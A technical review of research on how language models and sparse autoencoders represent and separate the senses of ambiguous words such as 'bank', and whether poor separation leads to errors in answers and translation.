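The idea comes from research on static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, like a transformer's starting embeddings. Suppose someone labelled every "tie" in a huge text as either clothing or a drawn match, and trained a separate vector for each sense. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proved that, under a simplified statistical model of text, the ordinary vector for the word is roughly the average of the two, weighted by frequency:

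v ≈ f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂ / (f₁ + f₂) · v₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times each sense occurs. If the two main senses of "bank" were as frequent as they are in CoarseWSD-20, the financial sense would have a weight of 96% and the river sense 4%.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and trained vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the vectors predicted by the formula. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still about 0.76.

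A vector can be split into a sum in many ways, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. Arora and colleagues solved this problem by decomposing all the words' vectors at once and making them share parts. Their method, sparse coding, finds about 2,000 directions such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five. "Tie" therefore has to share its clothing direction with words like "trousers" and "blouse". The other four directions for "tie" were close to words about sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction was a mistake, as a word's fifth direction often was.

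Another test measured how well the method could identify a word's true senses among 20 candidates. When it selected four, 65% of the selections were correct and they included 75% of the true senses, which is about as well as non-native speakers of English did. But the method uses only 2,000 directions, far fewer than the number of senses in WordNet, and a rare sense contributes so little to the sum that it is hard to tell from noise.

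### "Left" in the layers of BERT

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied sparse coding to BERT's hidden states, fitting one dictionary to all layers at once to follow a single entry through the network. Entry 30 responds to the word "left". In layer 0, its strongest activations include text about a man who left his family, a left hand and the left wing of a political party. By layer 2 most are about leaving, and by layer 4 all are.

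To measure this, Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus, whose words have part-of-speech labels. In layer 0, entry 30 was equally active on the verb "left" and on other uses of the word. In layer 4, its activations for the two groups barely overlapped. A classifier using only this activation identified the verbs with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, although it had to label every word rather than just one.

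The classifier's score measures grammar more than meaning, so it doesn't show that the entry separates the "departed" sense of "left" from the "remaining" sense. In layer 2, one of the entry's strongest activations was still on "what was left of this tropical depression", where "left" is a verb form but means "remaining".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most recent research replaces sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

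f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in f is that feature's strength. Because of the ReLU, each strength is either zero or positive. The learned offset b_enc acts as a threshold for each feature, and b_dec is a common starting point for all hidden states. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 numbers, so an autoencoder with an expansion ratio of 32 has 24,576 features.

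Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its weight. Without this second penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy every hidden state perfectly without learning anything useful. The columns of W_dec must keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to match. Some newer designs replace the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

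Nothing in this loss refers to meaning. Suppose the hidden state of "bank" is (3, 1) in a sentence about money and (3, −1) in one about a river, where the first number represents the word and the second the topic. An autoencoder could represent these states in at least three ways:

| Dictionary | Active in the money sentence | Active in the river sentence | Total activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
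| Word and topic | "bank" 3, money 1 | "bank" 3, river 1 | 4 | 0 |
| One feature per sense | financial bank 3.16 | river bank 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Word only | "bank" 3 | "bank" 3 | 3 | 1 |

Using one feature per sense gives a lower loss than using word and topic features, but it takes two dictionary entries for "bank" alone. Word and topic features may be better when the dictionary is small, because the money feature can also serve for "loan" and the river feature for "shore". A strong penalty λ can also erase the distinction between the senses. In the first dictionary, the best activation for a topic feature is 1 − λ/2, so at λ = 2 the topic features fall to zero while the "bank" feature still has an activation of 2.

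### Comparing the strongest features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, introduced PS-Eval to test whether features distinguish senses. It consists of 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, in which the test word is a single GPT-2 token. Each sentence goes into a template with a separate slot for the word. Minegishi and colleagues find the most active feature at the word in each sentence and check whether it is the same one:

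| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest features | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that have the same meaning. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

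A dictionary with exactly one feature per word form would have the same strongest feature in both halves of every pair, giving 556 true positives and 556 false positives. Recall would be 100%, specificity 0%, and precision and accuracy both 50%. F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, even though the dictionary contains no information about senses. Minegishi and colleagues work out the opposite case, in which features are active at random, and get a specificity of almost 100% and an F1 of almost 0. They therefore warn against relying on specificity alone and recommend accuracy or F1 as safer. However, accuracy is at chance for both dictionaries, while F1 is low only for the random one, so accuracy is the safer of the two.

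They tested three publicly available autoencoders:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66% | 94% | 38% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 72% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% | 0.60 |

For Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature was about as accurate as chance at showing whether two uses of a word had the same meaning. Even for GPT-2, the strongest feature was the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings.

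The Gemma features came from layer 20 of 26, which may be too late in the network. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of words with slang and literal uses, left out layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers because hardly any features there were active enough on the test words. It suggests this is because late layers mostly represent the prediction of the next token.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, by default with a ReLU, an expansion ratio of 32 and hidden states from layer 4. They ranked activation functions by F1, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. The accuracies in this table follow from their other figures:

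| Activation function | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 0.762 | 72% |
| JumpReLU, threshold starting at 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.667 | 50% |
| TopK, k = 384 | 62% | 0.655 | 67% |

The JumpReLU autoencoder scores almost exactly the same as a dictionary with one feature per word form. TopK has a lower F1 than JumpReLU, but its accuracy is about two thirds. ReLU's lead over TopK is more secure, since its accuracy in layer 6 is about 73%, compared with 52% for TopK.

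These autoencoders are not very sparse. The ReLU version has 531 features active at once and the JumpReLU version 729, for a hidden state of only 768 numbers, so the ranking of activation functions may not hold for the sparser autoencoders that most researchers use. By default, the autoencoders were also trained on the Word-in-Context data itself. Training on general web text instead raised recall and lowered precision.

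### Depth, attention and the strongest feature

Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity rose from about layer 6 of GPT-2 onwards. In layer 4, it was much higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the full hidden state. They conclude that deep layers and attention help distinguish a word's senses.

Attention plausibly plays a role, since attention heads bring in the cue. But specificity also rises if the strongest feature changes for reasons unrelated to meaning, as the random dictionary shows. F1 was lower for attention than for the other two, which suggests that its strongest feature often also changed between sentences with the same meaning. In deeper layers, the autoencoders had more active features and larger errors, and either could make the strongest feature less stable.

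The strongest feature may not represent the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens this feature promotes. For "space", the tokens matched the sense well, with "flight" and "gravity" in a sentence about astronauts and "Layout" and "vacated" in one about a gap between teeth. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top tokens included "oons", "istics" and "park". They link "park" to social gatherings, but these tokens more likely complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark".

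The word-and-topic dictionary for "bank" would also fail this test, even though its money and river features separate the senses perfectly. Its strongest feature is "bank" in both sentences, so its accuracy would be 50%. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the strongest feature is a limitation and suggest comparing all the active features in future work.

### Counting the features that ignore sense

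Ait Hou and Hwa did look at all the active features, using ready-made autoencoders for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. For each of their 407 words from SemCor, they counted a feature as active if it responded to more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. A feature was sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation, the same cut-off as in their sense selectivity index for neurons. The table gives the average share of a word's active features that were sense-blind.

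| Layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In a 65,000-feature autoencoder for Pythia-410M, the share was between 19% and 36%. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem of word identity, and that making them four times larger doesn't help.

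Ait Hou and Hwa describe the sense-blind features as blending senses, but the count doesn't show that the senses are merged. In the word-and-topic dictionary, three features are active on "bank" and one of them is sense-blind. The sense-blind share is therefore 33%, near the top of the range they found, although the other two features identify the sense without error. A feature that marks nouns or the start of a sentence ought to be sense-blind too. A count of the words that have no feature separating their senses would be more useful.

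The true share of indifferent features could be higher than the measured one. With about ten sentences per sense, a feature with no real preference would still differ between senses by more than half a standard deviation about 28% of the time, if its activations were normally distributed. The true share could also be lower, because some features may look indifferent only when the cue comes after the ambiguous word, as it often does in SemCor sentences, and GPT-2 can't use it when processing that word.

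### Feature 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa give the example of feature 5132 of the smaller autoencoder in layer 8, which is sense-blind for 232 of their words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance". Its automatic label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is too narrow for a feature that is active on 47.5% of all inputs.

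The feature responds to 232 unrelated words, so it can't identify any one of them, although Ait Hou and Hwa take it to encode word form. It may be one of the features active on more than 10% of tokens, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Some of these features follow the position in a sentence or paragraph, some depend on the part of speech, and some regulate how certain the next prediction is. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the hidden states and trained a new autoencoder on the result, almost no such features reappeared, so they reflect something in the model rather than a flaw in the training of autoencoders.

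Nobody has tested which of these functions, if any, feature 5132 has. Its label is misleading in any case, and a researcher searching the website for features about loudness or size could easily pick it by mistake.

### Does a larger dictionary help?

PS-Eval suggests that a larger dictionary does help, up to a point. These are the accuracies of Minegishi and colleagues' own ReLU autoencoders:

| Number of features | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
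|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

With 1,112 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of almost three points. The 65.9% is also well below the 72% that the earlier F1 score implies for what seem to be the same settings, so results may vary considerably between training runs.

The disagreement with Ait Hou and Hwa is smaller than it appears. Most of the improvement in PS-Eval comes as the autoencoder grows to 24,576 features, and even their smaller autoencoder had more features than that. Going from 24,576 to 98,304 features, also a fourfold increase, lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in layer 4 and raised it by 3.2 points in layer 6.

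The two tests also measure different things. PS-Eval's accuracy improves when a sense feature replaces the word feature as the strongest. Ait Hou and Hwa's share falls only if features that ignore sense disappear or more features that distinguish senses become active. A larger dictionary could easily improve PS-Eval's accuracy without lowering that share.

A dictionary can also divide words too finely. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) describes a search engine that matches texts by autoencoder features instead of words. The paper treats a word as ambiguous relative to a feature if the word is present at least 60% of the time when the feature is active, but the feature is active at most 40% of the time when the word is present. "Bank" had several such features, some of which covered the same aspect of its meaning. PS-Eval would count two sentences about financial banks as a false negative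 if each had a different feature of this kind as its strongest.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the benefit of size levels off. In one example, a hidden state with two dimensions contains three true features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the hidden state is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder gives the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The first feature therefore appears strongest, although the second is, and this kind of error would mislead PS-Eval. Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder recovers all the features if they are so rare that two are almost never active together, but not in general. Their proof covers a simplified autoencoder without offsets or a sparsity penalty.

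On Gemma 2 2B, a larger dictionary did separate parts of speech better, though these categories are much coarser than word senses. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how distinct each feature's activations were for different parts of speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34 for the model's own hidden-state dimensions, 0.54 with 16,000 features and 0.60 with 65,000. Any feature active for only one category automatically scored 1, so part of the gain may simply reflect features that are active less often.

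### Training an autoencoder to separate "too" from "too"

Changing the loss may help more than adding features. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a second, much smaller autoencoder to rebuild the feature directions of the first. The loss penalizes the first autoencoder when its directions are easy to rebuild, because that suggests its features are mixtures of a few shared parts.

In layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, an ordinary autoencoder with 20,480 features had a single feature for "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". With the penalty, each use had its own feature. "Let" went from one feature to three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary autoencoder with 65,536 features merged the "cookies" that people bake with the ones that websites store, and training with the penalty separated them. Replacing GPT-2's hidden states with the versions rebuilt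 by the penalized autoencoder raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary autoencoder.

Levinson found these words by searching for features that had split, so the examples don't show how often the method works. The uses of "too" and "let" also differ in grammar, so "cookies" is the best example of a difference in sense, but Levinson had not finished training the Gemma autoencoders. An automatic score for how well a description of a feature predicts its activations rose by 7.6% on average in GPT-2. For "too", it fell from 0.73 for the merged feature to 0.68 and 0.17 for the separate ones, so a high score doesn't mean a feature is limited to one sense.

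Results for very common words also depend on the autoencoder. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of autoencoders on 474 tokens in Gemma 2 2B by counting the layers in which each token's feature was necessary. The two families' counts were within two layers of each other 93% of the time for tokens from code and mathematics, but only 29% of the time for function words. A feature for a word like "too" may therefore be necessary in one autoencoder and redundant in another.

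### Untrained networks and random features

A network with random weights has learned nothing about senses, so its features provide a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to describe each feature, then scored the feature by how well the description predicted where it was active. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the randomised networks scored nearly as well as those from the trained ones.

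In the randomised networks, features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they covered more tokens in deeper layers. A feature for the word "bank" is easy to describe and can get a high score even in a network that has not learned the word's meanings, because every occurrence of the word starts from the same embedding. A high automatic score is therefore weak evidence that a feature distinguishes between senses.

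Other measures do show an effect of training. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, compares Pythia-1B before and after training. Features from the trained model did only slightly better on automatic descriptions but much better on most tests with human-defined categories. Nobody has published PS-Eval results for a randomised network, but they would probably resemble those of a dictionary with one feature per word form, with an F1 of about 0.67.

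In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a few features to recognise a category, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In one of the restricted versions, though, feature directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

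Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%, although all four explained 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same is true of word senses, an autoencoder is likely to find the financial sense of "bank" long before the river sense.

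## Testing whether poorly separated senses lead to errors

Cosine distances, neurons and autoencoder features describe what happens inside a model, but users see only its answers. The idea that poor separation leads to errors combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Words: a model misreads a word more often if it separates the word's senses poorly | Separation and errors on the same sentences, with equally common senses and equally clear cues |
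| Models: a model that separates senses poorly makes more errors than one that separates them well | Both measurements in many models of similar size and training |
| Repair: improving the separation corrects the answer | A change to the word's hidden state that works better than an equally large but irrelevant change |

One claim can be true without the others. If a model's training data contains few examples of a rare sense, the model may both separate that sense poorly and seldom choose it. The claim about words would then be true, but moving the hidden state towards the rare sense might not change the answer.

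### Reading "bank" too early

If John goes fishing and walks over to the bank, can he make an ATM transaction there? A model that answers yes has probably taken "bank" to mean a financial institution. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain such errors with the LLM race conditions hypothesis, named after a programming fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

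A transformer's layers run in order, so a model can work out a word's sense too late for it to affect the answer. When the question mark attends to "bank" in layer 11, it gets the version of "bank" that layer 10 produced. Suppose the information from "fishing" doesn't reach "bank" until layer 15, but the heads that carry information from "bank" to the question mark are in layers 8 to 12. The question mark then receives the ambiguous version, even if the hidden state of "bank" represents the right sense a few layers later.

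The hypothesis is therefore that "bank" has to incorporate its context before the final token takes information from "bank", and that errors occur when the final token does so too early. If that is right, errors depend on how well the senses are separated in the layers where later tokens take information from the word. A measurement in the last layer could find the senses well separated even in a sentence that the model misinterpreted.

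Lepori and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 13B trained to follow instructions. They used three sets of questions, which covered ambiguous words from CoarseWSD-20, facts and gender. The questions came in pairs, and a model got credit only if it answered both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell when the prompts contained distracting material.

The team blocked attention at different depths to find which layers matter. The answers depended on a critical window of layers that ended near layer 20, about halfway through Gemma 2 9B. The team then read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt so that the model describes it in words. The readings differed between correctly and incorrectly answered questions in the direction the hypothesis predicts. This comparison is the closest anyone has come to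 testing the claim about words, since it relates the state of a word to errors on the same questions. But it shows only a correlation, and a confusing sentence could produce both an unclear hidden state and a wrong answer.

The causal tests change the hidden states. Cross-patching is activation patching between two prompts. Back-patching runs the same prompt twice and copies a state from a late layer of the first run into an earlier layer of the second. The question's tokens can then attend to a state for "bank" that already reflects its context. The inserted state normally passes through some layers again, so any gain could come from the extra processing rather than from having the state available earlier. A "frozen" variant, which holds the inserted state fixed, helps to rule out the extra processing as the cause.

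Back-patching produced gains of more than 30%, but only when Lepori and colleagues searched for the best pair of layers separately for each question. No single pair did as well across all questions. Searching question by question will find some successes by luck. If each of 20 pairs had an independent 5% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The comparison with random noise is therefore essential. The search also requires knowing the right answer in advance, and the team doesn't present these interventions as practical.

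### Later tests of back-patching and repeated prompts

Research on other tasks gives reasons for caution about back-patching. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) applied it to questions that require combining two facts. The control inserted a state from a prompt with a different answer. The first run sampled 78 pairs of layers, and later runs retested the best two. The table gives the accuracy gain over the control, in percentage points.

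| Layers | First run | Second run | Third run, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 13 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| From 19 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.8 | −1.0 |

The best pair of layers was not the same in every run, and a researcher who had done only the second run would have picked the wrong layers. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model carries out the second step. The pair from layer 16 to layer 13 did beat its control in every run, so the gains may not be pure noise.

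*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated back-patching up to ten times in models that process both images and text, using the settings that had worked best. After the first round, accuracy fell for all but one combination of task and model. The paper suggests that each round makes the states less like those the earlier layers learned to handle. So if back-patching fails, that wouldn't disprove the race conditions hypothesis, because the inserted state may be correct but in a form the earlier layers can't use.

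Repeating the whole prompt avoids that problem. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. With reasoning off, repetition significantly helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none. With reasoning on, its effect was neutral to slightly positive.

These gains fit the idea that models make mistakes because of the order in which they process text. But repetition mainly gets around the causal mask. In the fishing example, the cue already comes before "bank", so the mask isn't the problem. Repetition also doesn't let "bank" pass through more layers before attention from the question mark reaches it. Written reasoning allows more processing, because each new token passes through the whole network with the earlier conclusions available to it. None of these later experiments tested word senses.

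### When "doctor" means "forest"

A prompt can also give a familiar word a new meaning, as contracts and technical manuals often do. Wang (2026) measured how much the old meaning interferes in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. The method is adapted from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model then has to give a word related to "doctor". The intended answer is "forest" and the familiar association is "hospital". A neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class".

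For each prompt, the score is

S = log P(intended answer) − log P(familiar association)

Interference is the average S of the neutral prompts minus the S of the conflict prompt. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, S averaged 16.64 for the neutral prompts and was 8.03 for "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. S is a natural logarithm, so "forest" went from about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" to about 3,000 times as likely. The old meaning had a large effect, but the model still strongly preferred the right answer, so even large interference doesn't always cause an error.

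In all eleven model settings, from 1 to 9 billion parameters, average interference was between 1.31 and 2.71. Interference was smallest (1.16) when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, as in "small means big", and largest (3.97) when the meanings were unrelated. For words that already had the second meaning, such as "jaguar" for the car, it was 2.66.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the familiar association when the prompt gave no definition. Interference was 0.114 higher for each additional unit of this preference, after controlling for word frequency, model size and other factors. The relationship held for unrelated meanings, technical definitions and words like "jaguar", but not for opposites.

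To see what would restore the lost preference, Wang copied hidden states from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Patching the defined word, the intended answer inside the definition, and the later mention of the defined word together recovered 92% to 106% of the loss. At the same layer, every patch of one or two positions recovered less. When the state for the intended answer came from another test item instead, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The changes in Gemma 2 2B's logits show why:

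| Source of the state for the intended answer | Intended answer | Familiar association | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching neutral prompt | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Another test item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

Both patches weakened the familiar association, but only the matching patch preserved the intended answer. Suppressing a word's wrong meaning is therefore not enough if support for the right meaning also falls.

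The 92% to 106% range overstates the repair. Two of the three patched positions are where the prompts differ, so patching them in an early layer is almost the same as rewriting the prompt without "small". The chosen layer was 2 or 3 in three of the five models. As Wang acknowledges, the state from the other test item may have failed only because it represented the wrong word, since that item usually had a different intended answer. The experiment also used only opposites, for which the strength of the old association did not predict interference, and it did not measure the separation between two senses.

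### Why multilingual models separate senses less well

To test the claim about models, Trott and Rivière compared 20 single-language models with four multilingual ones from the same families, using RAW-C and 812 similar Spanish sentence pairs. They scored the models by R², as in the Pythia experiments. After allowing for size, language and layer depth, R² was 0.16 lower in the multilingual models, a quarter of the 0.64 level of agreement between people on the English sentences.

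The researchers examined three possible causes of the gap between multilingual and monolingual models. In multilingual models, the hidden states pointed in slightly more similar directions, and the tokenisers split words into more pieces. Attention to the disambiguating cue was also weaker, but only in Spanish. Once the regression included all three factors, knowing whether a model was multilingual no longer improved the fit, so the factors statistically account for the whole gap.

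They don't contribute equally, though. A rough breakdown comes from multiplying the size of each difference by its estimated effect on R²:

| Factor | Difference in multilingual models | Effect on R² per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of the hidden states' spread | −0.02 | 1.2 | −0.02 |
| Tokens per ambiguous word | +0.23 | −0.58 | −0.13 |
| Attention to the cue, in Spanish | about −0.09 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

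By this estimate, word splitting accounts for most of the gap, and the shape of the embedding space accounts for very little. Adding the shape measure alone to the regression also barely improved the fit. Models that attended more to the cue did worse, so the contribution from attention has the opposite of the expected sign.

With only four multilingual models, the gap attributed to the number of tokens per word could be due to something else that distinguishes those models. Part of the gap might also come from the measurement. When a tokeniser splits "lamb" into pieces, an experimenter has to combine several vectors into one, which may hide a distinction that the model can still use. Most importantly, R² measures agreement with human ratings, so it doesn't show that multilingual models misread more sentences.

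Other evidence suggests that separation and accuracy don't rise together. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, a survey of the field, Navigli (2026) reports that accuracy consistently increases with model size. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored about 61% and GPT-4 about 70%, while models with 7 billion parameters did worse. But in the layer-by-layer measurements by Ma and colleagues, larger models did not reliably separate homonyms better. These studies used different models and sentences, so the mismatch is only suggestive.

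### Errors on less common senses

When language models still choose the wrong sense, they often choose a more common one. Navigli reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, roughly matched ConSeC, the best specialised system, on ordinary text. A human annotator scored 91.3, well above both. GPT-4o scored 77% on a set covering 42 subject areas and only 45.6 on one chosen for its difficulty. Newer models probably do better, since Philippov and colleagues found scores of around 95% on general text in mid-2026.

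Some of these errors come from the test format. Many of GPT-4o's wrong choices were not serious, and when it could write its own definition instead of picking one from WordNet, it gave a suitable meaning up to 96% of the time. But that figure comes from ordinary text, where words mostly have their common senses.

Translation is a more practical test because it often forces a model to choose a sense. If it translates "a shot of whisky" with the word for an injection, the mistake is obvious. The DiBiMT benchmark tests this with English sentences that each contain an ambiguous word, and with lists of good and bad translations of that word that people have checked. GPT-4 gave a good translation in about 70% of cases on average, and in about 60% for some languages. Navigli notes that systems can mistranslate less common senses even when they score well on BLEU, a standard measure of overall translation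 quality.

A model may mistranslate an English word because it doesn't know the right word in the other language, so a wrong translation doesn't prove that it misread the English. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (Barua, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem of this kind. For example, Farsi has different words for the fruit "date" depending on its ripeness and dryness, so a model can understand the English sentence and still choose the wrong word. The test has 1,377 sentence pairs in nine languages and leaves out cases where the English word has several senses.

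GPT-4 scored between 67% and 85%, depending on the language. In seven of the nine languages, always choosing the most common translation beat both of the smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 1.1 7B. When Barua and colleagues gave these models written explanations of the differences between the words, accuracy rose by up to 23 points. Much of the problem was therefore missing vocabulary, which separating English senses better would not fix.

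### Does frequency explain both?

A sense's rarity in the training data could cause both weak separation and errors, without the weak separation causing the errors. The model has few examples from which to learn a distinct representation of the rare sense. It also learns to favor the more common sense, and may choose it even when the two are well separated.

Favouring a word's more common sense is often reasonable. In American English texts, "may" expresses possibility about 83% of the time ("it may rain") and permission or a similar meaning 17% of the time ("you may leave"), odds of about 5 to 1. After seeing a cue that is twice as likely with the permission sense, the probability of that sense is still only 29%. If the cue is 20 times as likely, the probability rises to 80%. A model that combines these frequencies with the cues will make most of its errors on rare senses with weak cues,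 even if it combines them perfectly.

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested "may" and "must" in seven models. About 84% of the uses of "must" express obligation and 16% express an inference, as in "he must be at school". "May" has the opposite pattern. For each sense, the team averaged the word's hidden states over labelled sentences, then assigned new sentences to the sense with the closer average.

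| Model and sentences | "May", common sense | "May", rare sense | "Must", common sense | "Must", rare sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no context | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, no context | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| GPT-2, clear context | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B, clear context | 100% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Başar and colleagues conclude that the models favor a word's more frequent sense unless they have a cue, which can override that preference. The results with clear context show that a rare sense needn't be poorly separated. The results without context are harder to interpret because the useful cue, such as "must be" or "may have", often comes after the word. GPT-2 and Pythia read left to right, so they can't use that cue when they process the word. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, scored between 87% and 99% on the same sentences.

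The method also doesn't inherently favour common senses, because it compares each sentence with two averages and ignores how often each sense occurs. Vector length may explain the results instead. In many left-to-right models, the hidden state of a text's first token is a far longer vector than those of later tokens. A few sentences such as "May I come in?" could therefore dominate the average for permission, leaving almost every other sentence closer to the average for possibility. "Must be the wind" could do the same to the inference sense of "must". Adding a context sentence before each example would remove this problem as well as the ambiguity. Normalising the vectors before averaging them would show how much vector length matters.

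Başar and colleagues also calculated how predictable each modal was in sentences with clear context, a measurement that doesn't rely on the averages. For the larger models, "may" was more predictable when it expressed possibility and "must" when it expressed obligation, even though the models' hidden states separated both senses well. This suggests that the frequency of a sense can affect a model's predictions without weakening the separation, although the two kinds of context might also differ in other ways.

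The sense frequencies come from published studies of English texts, since nobody has counted these senses in the models' training data. A stronger test would be to train small models on text in which pairs of unrelated words share one spelling, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment with word vectors, and then vary how often each meaning occurs and measure both separation and errors. If words with equally frequent meanings still differed in separation, and the poorly separated ones caused more errors, frequency couldn't be the whole explanation.

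### Correct predictions from similar vectors

Scott and colleagues found that the distances between senses shrink in late layers while the predictions stay different, which is evidence against a simple link between distance and error. A small cosine distance near the end of a network is a poor reason to expect a mistake.

Their finding doesn't rule out the race conditions hypothesis, which concerns an earlier stage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance was largest in layers 7 to 16 of 28 and fell afterwards. If attention has already carried information about the word to later tokens by then, the fall doesn't affect how the model interprets the word at those tokens. Scott and colleagues also compared next-token predictions rather than scoring answers to questions, so they didn't test whether sentences with smaller distances led to more mistakes.

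Search engines that retrieve documents by the cosine similarity of late-layer vectors are an important exception, because the distance between vectors directly determines the results. If senses are poorly separated, such a search engine could return a page about river banks to someone asking about loans, even if the same model would answer a question about either correctly. Scott and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test a search system.

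### How strong the case is for each claim

Language models plausibly make more errors on words whose senses they separate poorly, but this is unproven. Lepori and colleagues' readings of hidden states support the link for particular questions in three models, and rare senses clearly cause more errors. However, no experiment described here measures separation and errors word by word while holding the frequency of the senses constant, so poor separation may mostly be a sign that a sense is rare or its cue is weak.

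There is little evidence that poorly separated senses lead models to make errors. The multilingual study explains differences in separation but doesn't measure errors, and the evidence on model size suggests that accuracy improves where separation does not. Testing two models on sentences with uncommon senses is a better way to choose between them than comparing their cosine distances.

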